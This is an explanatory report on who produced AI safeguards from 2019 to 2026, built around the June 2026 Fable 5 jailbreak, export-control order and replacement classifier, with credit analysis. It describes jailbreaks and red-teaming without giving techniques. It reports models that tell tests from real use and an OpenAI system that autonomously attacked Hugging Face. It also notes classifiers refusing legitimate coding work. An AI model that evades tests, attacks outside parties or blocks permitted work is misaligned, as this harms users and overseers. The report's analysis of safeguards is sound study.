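# Which actors actually produced AI safety measures from 2019 to 2026

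## What an AI safeguard is, and who makes them

An AI safeguard is a measure in force that is meant to reduce harm by changing what an artificial intelligence system, its developer or its users can do. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bioweapon is a safeguard, and so is a law that makes websites take down sexual deepfakes. Between 2019 and December 2026, such measures came from companies, legislatures, government agencies, testing institutes, courts, researchers, campaigners and large customers, often from several at once. Most concern general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks.

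### Safeguards, commitments, proposals and principles

A measure counts as a safeguard only once it operates, as an episode from June 2026 shows. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, because officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's protections. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. It also switched off Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer protections that it had given to selected cyber-defenders.

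Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That filter is a safeguard. In the same post, Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to its future models. This is a commitment, and it becomes a safeguard when the testers have the model. The company also set out a draft scheme for scoring jailbreaks, the techniques that bypass a model's protections, by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily someone can find them. The scheme is a proposal until companies adopt it. A principle, such as "AI should be fair and transparent", is looser than any of these because it doesn't specify who must act or what they must do.

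People often mistake commitments for safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks set out how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises an earlier instalment of the same international work, notes that implementation can be mixed and is hard for outsiders to verify, so the 12 frameworks represent a smaller, unknown number of safeguards.

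### Where safeguards act

Some safeguards sit inside the model. Developers train it to decline dangerous requests, and the refusal becomes part of how it behaves.

Other safeguards sit around the model, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, so that a user who narrowly gets past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, which means it also refuses more legitimate work. The distinction between safeguards inside and around a model matters for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a person running a private copy can leave the classifier out.

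Safeguards further from the model include company rules about who can approve a release and on what evidence, and conditions that a buyer writes into a contract or an app store sets for listing a product. A legal safeguard is a duty with a penalty for breaching it. For example, according to the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025*, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images flagged as non-consensual, including deepfakes, within 48 hours or face civil penalties of up to $51,000 per violation.

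Developers usually stack several of these, an approach they call defence in depth, since each layer fails sometimes.

### Frontier models and how people test them

Many of the measures since 2023 apply only to frontier models, which Bengio and colleagues describe as particularly capable general-purpose AI. That is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers have often used training compute instead: the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. President Biden's executive order of 2023 set its reporting line at 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about

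6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens of training text),

where a token is a word or part of one. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text comes to 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^26.

A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can do that sum before training starts. But compute is a proxy for capability, and it is becoming a worse one. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, instead has the director of the National Security Agency designate "covered frontier models" from classified tests of their hacking ability, which is closer to what officials fear. The order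 still lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, and a developer can ask whether its own model meets the designation.

An evaluation is a structured trial of what a model can do or tends to do, often run before release. Red-teaming is the adversarial version, in which people try to make the system misbehave so that the developer can fix the faults they find. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking its protections, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but the government had a report of a narrow jailbreak within three days of launch. Evaluations may also miss dangerous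 abilities because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

### What each group of actors can do

When a developer keeps its model's parameters private, only the developer can change the model, and anyone else who wants a change has to persuade, pay or force the developer to make it. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone with the skill and the computers can retrain a downloaded copy and may remove its safeguards.

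A legislature can bind every company in its territory, including those that would never sign a pledge, but it is slow. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025 and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to comply. An executive agency with an existing power can act in days, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, but the power may fit the case badly. Congress did not write export controls to judge whether a chatbot's filter is good enough. Government testing institutes, chiefly AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, have expert testers and no product to sell, but they generally depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

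Courts can award damages after a harm and set conditions on how people use a system. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six governance arrangements, describes a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The court let judges keep using the program but required written warnings about its limits and barred them from basing a sentence on it. The court could impose these restrictions without being able to check the program's method, which was a trade secret, but a court can hardly repair a system it does not understand.

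Cloud providers, app stores and large buyers can refuse a product without a statute or a lawsuit. Anthropic sells Fable 5 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and any of the three could decline to carry it. Researchers find faults and invent methods. Campaigners and journalists can make a fault harder to ignore, and employees can reveal one that outsiders would never see. Researchers, campaigners, journalists and employees can rarely impose a safeguard themselves, so they depend on persuading or pressuring those who can.

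Summits bring governments and companies together but have no power of their own over developers. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that states still control these processes, from setting the agenda to implementing what is agreed.

*Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal) places regulatory schemes on a triangle whose corners are states, firms and non-governmental organisations. Three categories seem too few for AI, because a court, a legislature and a testing institute all belong to "the state" but have little else in common. A later work, *The governor's dilemma* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues), is more useful here. It argues that no governor has the capabilities to govern alone, so each relies on agents, and more competent agents are harder to control. The Commerce Department, for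 example, could take Fable 5 away from its users but needed Anthropic to build the fix.

### Four roles in making a safeguard

Different actors often originate the idea for a safeguard, build it, compel its adoption and verify that it works. In the Fable 5 case, a finding by Amazon's researchers prompted the new classifier, although Anthropic already used classifiers of the same general kind. The Commerce Department compelled a response by keeping the model offline. Anthropic built the classifier, working with the government. CAISI tested the old and new protections and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

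The episode had someone in all four roles, but on the available evidence it probably added little protection. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones could spot the same software flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). The new classifier also flags more innocent coding requests.

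### Present harms and catastrophes

Safeguards also differ in the harm they address. A present-harm safeguard addresses harms already happening to identifiable people, such as sexual deepfakes or a chatbot's advice on self-harm. A catastrophic-risk safeguard addresses mass-casualty misuse, severe cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems. California passed one of each in 2025. SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, and SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks.

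The evidence behind the two differs. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a victim can point to the image, and anyone can check whether the platform removed it in time. In 2025, several AI companies added protections to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. No one can tell how many attacks those protections prevented, if any. Bengio and colleagues call this general problem an evidence dilemma, because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do nothing, but waiting for proof may mean acting only after the damage is done. Cybersecurity falls into both categories, since the same model can help with a petty break-in or an attack on a power grid.

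### Four periods, 2019 to 2026

Principles and staged releases filled the years from 2019 to 2022.

- In 2019 OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, citing the danger of misuse.
- By the end of that year companies, governments and civil society groups had issued some 84 statements of AI principles.
- In 2020 fourteen states and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for discussing policy.
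- The same year OpenAI offered GPT-3, a much larger model, only through its own servers and to applicants it had approved.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 2023 and 2024 brought pledges and the first company frameworks.

- In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release.
- In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework.
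- In October 2023 President Biden signed the executive order with the 10^26 reporting line.
- In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and set up AISI.
- In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- In August 2024 the EU's AI Act entered into force, with most of its duties still to come.

The first statutory duties aimed at frontier developers arrived in 2025, while the US federal government was moving the other way.

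- In January President Trump revoked Biden's order.
- In February the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit.
- In May Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.
- In August the EU's duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply.
- In September California enacted SB 53.
- In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous.

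In 2026 the US government began to intervene in individual releases.

- In April Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to a handful of partners only.
- On 2 June Trump signed the order on frontier models, under which developers may volunteer a model to the government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
- On 12 June the government issued the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.
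- On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers with the administration's approval, as O'Brien reported.
- On 30 June Washington lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, confirmed for Deutsche Welle.
- In July CNBC's sources described officials dictating who gets new models, while a White House official denied that it approves releases, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).
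- In August the administration finished its voluntary testing framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
- On 10 September the framework was still secret, as the title of CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* indicates.

The order of 2 June expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The directive ten days later did not contradict the order, because it rested on export control powers, which that clause does not affect.

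### Betting on an actor

Anyone who decides where to put effort, money or legal power is betting on some actor. A foundation that pays for model evaluations assumes that someone with power over developers will use the results, and a legislator who writes a disclosure law assumes that someone competent will read the disclosures.

One well-developed bet on private actors comes from RAND, the US research organisation. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, start from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time. They reviewed literature, interviewed practitioners and drew on five tabletop exercises, and they assign business and civil society three roles:

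- Managing technical and operational risks. Frontier developers, cloud providers and firms that use AI in high-risk settings could maintain separate risk teams, set formal routes for raising concerns and document safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its use. Smaller firms could start with a named executive, an inventory of their AI uses, a rough sorting of those uses by risk, and a way for a human to override the system where the consequences are serious.
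- Shaping incentives. Large purchasers, investors, insurers and industry consortia could write safety criteria into procurement, due diligence and assurance.
- Supporting social stability and public trust. Employers, unions, philanthropies, professional bodies and community organisations could retrain workers, prepare communities for shocks and give credible information about AI.

Much of this is still only proposed. The third role also falls mostly outside safeguards as defined here, since retraining a worker softens the effects of AI without changing what any system can do. *Beyond Regulation*, a published response to the RAND study, argues that the scheme relies too heavily on voluntary corporate governance and on the firms that deploy AI. That seems right at least for small deployers, because a company with a careful inventory of its AI tools still cannot change the underlying models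 if the developers keep the parameters private. The purchasing role looks stronger, because a large customer can withhold money.

The premise that government is slow also needs some qualification. RAND published the study on 24 June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline under a government order issued three days after the model's release. The government acted quickly enough that month, but it lacked an agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies taking a model offline.

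*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), another RAND study, advises decision-makers to consider concentrating on the more promising approaches that need no federal involvement. Winter and Bullock, by contrast, argue in *Radical Optionality* that the institutions needed to govern transformative AI will take years to build, so society has to start before the technology arrives. Either approach can fail, since a company can drop a voluntary measure when a competitor pulls ahead, and a new president can revoke a predecessor's order, as Trump did in January 2025.

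## How to work out who deserves credit for a safeguard

Choosing which actors to back depends on knowing what each has achieved. That is hard to establish because several actors often push for the same safeguard at once, they deliberate in private, and most of them have a stake in who gets the credit. Crediting an actor also requires a claim about what would have happened had that actor done nothing, which nobody can observe. Researchers have four main indirect ways to approach this problem.

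### Four methods

The simplest method is to compare dates. If a company adds a filter two weeks after someone sues it, the lawsuit may be the reason, and the case is stronger if similar companies that nobody sued made no change. But other events in those two weeks, such as the release of a stronger model or the loss of a large customer, could also explain the filter. The order of events can also mislead, since a company that expects a law may comply before the legislature passes it.

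Process tracing means following a single case step by step and checking the evidence against what each explanation predicts. Political scientists who use it classify tests by how much they prove. An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out. Suppose a regulator's threat caused a company to build a filter. The engineers must then have started after the company learned of the threat, so a work log with an earlier start date would rule out that explanation. A later start date would prove little, because the log would look the same if a journalist's call that morning had been the real cause. Passing a smoking-gun test nearly confirms an explanation. An email from the chief executive reading "build this or they will shut us down" would pass, but the lack of one would mean little, since companies seldom publish such emails. Hoop evidence is almost certain to exist if the explanation is true,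 and smoking-gun evidence is very unlikely to exist if it is false. Process tracing gives the best evidence about causes, but it covers one case at a time and depends on what the participants choose to release.

A third method is to compare an early proposal with the later rule and look for shared wording. An unusual definition or an odd number in both texts is good evidence that the drafters knew the proposal or a text derived from it. It does not show that they would have written no rule otherwise. A looser resemblance shows even less. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recalls that days before the government took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessment finds too risky. That resemblance is not enough to credit Amodei with the idea,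 because officials used an existing export power and the order lacked the protection against arbitrary decisions that he had also asked for.

Scorecards mark each company on a list of practices, such as outside testing before release. They can show how an industry changes from year to year, but not why. Graders work largely from what companies publish, so a company can raise its mark by writing better documents. A coarse scorecard can also miss changes. Fable 5 would have been marked "yes" for "uses classifiers" both before and after the June order.

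### Common mistakes

People tend to count announcements as results and to believe whoever claims the credit. When the Fable 5 controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had "worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Anthropic wrote that it had "moved quickly to address the reported bypass". Both statements may be true, but they don't help much in working out whose part was necessary.

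Threats lead to the opposite error of giving too little credit, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. OpenAI restricted its launch of GPT-5.6 in late June after a government request, so a researcher who counted only formal orders would conclude that the government had no influence on it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the Anthropic order as saying that "companies will not screw with the White House".

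It is also easy to credit an actor with a safeguard that would have been adopted anyway. A law that requires what every company already does changes little at first, although it may stop companies from dropping the practice later.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order of 12 June 2026 is a good worked example because people on both sides talked to reporters and much of the sequence is known to the hour.

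Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to get access to Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned launch and that nobody objected.

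Amazon promptly told Anthropic, in which it had invested at least $13 billion, about the weakness its researchers had found. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the weakness to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was also worried about other companies' models.

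The rest followed within about a day:

- At 1 p.m. on Friday, by the account of an Anthropic source, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.
- At 5:21 p.m. a letter from Lutnick arrived. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model.
- By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both off for everyone.

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier and CAISI tested it.

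The administration blames Anthropic for the export controls. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that officials asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Sacks said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Sources in the same article said the government had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the 2 June executive order.

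Anthropic says it never refused to fix anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call gave no details, only the request to pull the model, and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The company considered the finding minor. On the day of the order, it argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if everyone were held to that standard. It said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute set out a fair and transparent process. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

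The accounts may be closer than they look. Answering a 90-minute ultimatum by arguing that the problem is trivial is not exactly refusing to fix it, but an official could easily take it as a refusal. Anthropic's complaint about missing details is also less convincing than it sounds with regard to the weakness itself, because Amazon had already told the company about it, but the government had not explained why it saw a national security threat. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers suspected the government was instead punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

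### The legal doubts

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. The breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

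Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis. Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia and China. But he restricted all foreign nationals, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

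A deeper problem is whether using a chatbot counts as an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only receives answers and never sees the model's weights (its trained parameters). Commerce's export bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The Commerce Department could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because foreign laboratories train their own models on the answers of American ones (a practice called distillation). Harvard Law Review considers this a stretch. The rules on deemed exports already exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

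Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some answers about cyberattacks might qualify, which would support controlling those answers. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not stop such answers, which was the point in dispute. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

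No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The doubts made little difference to the order's effect. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company complied in under five hours.

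### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides credit for a joint result. Each actor's credit is the amount it adds to the result when the actors arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

This example has three actors: a tester (Amazon), a developer (Anthropic) and the government (Commerce, including CAISI). We assume that all three together are certain to produce the fix, and that the tester and the developer alone produce it with probability *p*. No other combination of them produces it, because the tester is needed to find the weakness and the developer to repair it. The three actors can arrive in six orders.

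| Order of arrival | Tester adds | Developer adds | Government adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, developer, government | 0 | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| Developer, tester, government | *p* | 0 | 1 − *p* |
| Tester, government, developer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Government, tester, developer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Developer, government, tester | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Government, developer, tester | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up each column and dividing by six gives the government (1 − *p*)/3, and the tester and the developer (2 + *p*)/6 each.

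| Chance of a fix without the government | Government | Tester | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| *p* = 0.5 | 1/6 (17%) | 5/12 (42%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| *p* = 1 | 0 | 1/2 (50%) | 1/2 (50%) |

The government deserves between none and a third of the credit, depending on what Anthropic would have done with Amazon's report if no official had called. Nobody observed that, and it can't be calculated.

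The answer also depends on who counts as replaceable. Fox Business reported that five other companies had found a workaround, whereas Axios said only that at least five others had called officials. Suppose six testers, including Amazon, had each found the same weakness, and *p* is 0. The fix then requires the developer, the government and any one tester. The six testers together get 1/28 of the credit, about 4%, and the developer and the government get 27/56 each, about 48%. Amazon did the same work as before, but its share falls from a third to less than 1%.

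Finally, these shares measure how much each actor contributed to the fix, not how much the fix helped. If the new classifier added little protection, as seems likely, the actors share credit for a small benefit.

### Would Anthropic have fixed it anyway?

There is some evidence that *p* is high. Anthropic had received the finding from Amazon before the government acted. Anthropic says that in the month before launch it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. The company had also begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and fix jailbreaks, a policy it said had real drawbacks with customers. Anthropic presumably took these steps because it meant to fix some of the problems it found.

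The evidence for a low *p* seems stronger where it concerns this particular weakness. Anthropic thought the finding was nearly harmless, and customers were complaining that its filters were already too broad. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a fuller version of its jailbreak-scoring scheme, which classes a finding as informational and stops scoring it if the technique gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools. Weaker models had done the same things in the company's tests, so Amazon's finding would land at or near that level. Reviewers may raise a score at their discretion, but they would have had little apparent reason to do so here.

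Anthropic's later behaviour fits this reading. Anthropic reported that its next model, Claude Opus 5, has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds, so Anthropic could relax the filter more safely.

The methods described earlier help a little. The claim that the government caused the new classifier passes a hoop test, since by Anthropic's account it trained the classifier while working with the government after the order. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) comes closest to providing a smoking gun, stating that Anthropic added the new guardrails as part of its agreement with the government. But Axios reported on 30 June that it remained unclear which changes had met Commerce's concerns. Comparing wording doesn't help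 here, because Lutnick's letter was about the nationality of users and the fix was a filter that applies to everyone.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". This is about whether the order was needed once officials had complained. The government would still deserve some credit for a fix that Anthropic made under threat, so the quote isn't evidence for a high *p*, which is the chance of a fix with no government involvement of any kind.

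The value of *p* also depends on what counts as the fix and by when. For a classifier this strict by the end of June, *p* was probably well below one half. At *p* = 0.25, the government would get a quarter of the credit and the other two actors would get three eighths each. For a narrower repair later in the year, *p* could easily have been above one half. These are guesses, and Anthropic's internal records from 10 to 12 June would greatly improve them.

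### What the classifier cost

Anthropic said that at launch, before the order, Fable 5's safeguards on all topics triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Its announcement of the new classifier gives no figure for the increase in blocked harmless requests. A blocked user usually just gets a worse answer, because the less capable Opus 4.8 responds instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, some users complained that it restricted more coding tasks than before.

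The closest thing to a measurement is SecurityWeek's report that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. That figure covers all the loosening between the two models, including any unrelated to the June fix, so it can't show how much blocking the new classifier added. But it suggests that Anthropic came to regard most of Fable 5's blocking as unnecessary, at least for a model with weaker hacking skills.

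## Ideas from think tanks and evaluation nonprofits

Credit for the frontier safety framework is easier to assign than credit for the Fable 5 classifier, because Anthropic, the first company to adopt a framework, named its source. When it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, Anthropic credited the nonprofit ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that had inspired the policy. ARC Evals was the testing arm of the Alignment Research Center, which former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano had founded. It soon became a separate organisation and took the name METR.

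### From a nonprofit's proposal to state law

The core of the idea was a stopping rule. A developer names in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous for its current protections, and stops if those abilities appear before better protections are ready.

Anthropic published its policy a week before METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) came out, but wrote in it that its commitments were "in the spirit of" a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were still developing, and of government proposals in Britain, the EU and the US. Companies rarely give credit away, so this is fairly strong evidence that the idea did not originate with Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, later gave METR less credit, listing its "initial primer" after the two companies' policies.

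The British government took up the idea within weeks. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomes the government's support for the approach under that name. Sixteen companies made the Seoul pledge in May 2024, four more joined later, and twelve had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of advisers for help. Its leaders included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group favoured transparency in its June 2025 report, and SB 53, a less strict bill than SB 1047, became law that September. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, dates from July 2025.

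The wording changed along the way:

| Text | Who decides what is too dangerous | What happens if protections fall short |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, September 2023 | The developer | The policy names conditions that make it "too dangerous to continue deploying" or scaling up |
| Anthropic's first RSP, September 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic pauses scaling or delays deployment |
| Seoul pledge, May 2024 | Each company, with input from governments as appropriate | The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" |
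| EU Code, July 2025 | Each company, but its risk tiers must be measurable and the model must not yet have reached at least one | The company goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Each large developer | The developer must follow its own framework, but the law doesn't itself order a halt |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Each large developer | Much the same as in California |

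In the United States, the duty to stop weakened even as the duty to have a framework grew stronger. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework but lets them choose the thresholds, so a developer could obey the law by keeping modest promises. New York's legislature had gone further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated by Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban. The EU Code stays closest to METR's original idea.

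California would probably have passed some law on frontier developers without METR, because its legislators had been working on one since early 2024. METR shaped the law's form. By 2025, legislators could require companies to do what several of them already said they did, which is much easier than inventing a safety standard.

### Compute thresholds and chip controls

In July 2023, the paper *Frontier AI Regulation* gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold above which a model might be dangerous enough to regulate. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, wrote it with co-authors who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. President Biden's executive order used the same figure less than four months later.

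The shared number is weaker evidence of borrowing than it looks, because 10^26 is the next power of ten above the research group Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4's training. Politico provided more direct evidence of a think tank's influence on the order as a whole when it reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting it. Politico also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving.

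California and New York both put the executive order's 10^26 compute threshold into law after the order was revoked. The EU chose a lower threshold of 10^25, which covered more of the models that already existed.

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), by Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the key early paper on chip controls. Khan and Flynn argued that China could not run advanced chip factories without equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and that if those three countries refused to sell it, China would have to keep buying its advanced chips from democracies. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of this equipment to China. It also restricted the most powerful AI chips themselves, which went beyond the paper's main proposal.

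CSET started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and some of its people had joined the government by the time of the rule. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, was running technology policy at the National Security Council, and he later joined Anthropic. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had worked in the White House before leaving to run RAND in 2022. Officials therefore probably knew the argument well, but it may not have decided the matter, because the government also wanted to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces.

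### Testing before release

Pre-release testing began before the best-known paper on it was published. ARC Evals tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude and reported on them in March 2023. It found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself to new machines and gathering resources without human help. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing before deployment since GPT-4's launch. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues from several companies and nonprofits, made the general case for such testing. The White House pledge on testing followed in July, and governments began setting up their own testing institutes in November.

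By 2025 OpenAI routinely had outside groups test its models before launch. The company told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that the testers of its o3 model included the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received early versions as well as final launch candidates.

Access has depended on the developer's consent, though. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, for which METR needed no permission.

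### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model also misses many problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage while a company is using it internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models. In Apollo's main example, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose too early in development for a test of the final version to catch it.

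After that attack Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" in September 2026. Both companies also signed up to outside evaluation in a White House accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. The terms differ, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out:

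| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people use internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its findings, with no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
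| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay |
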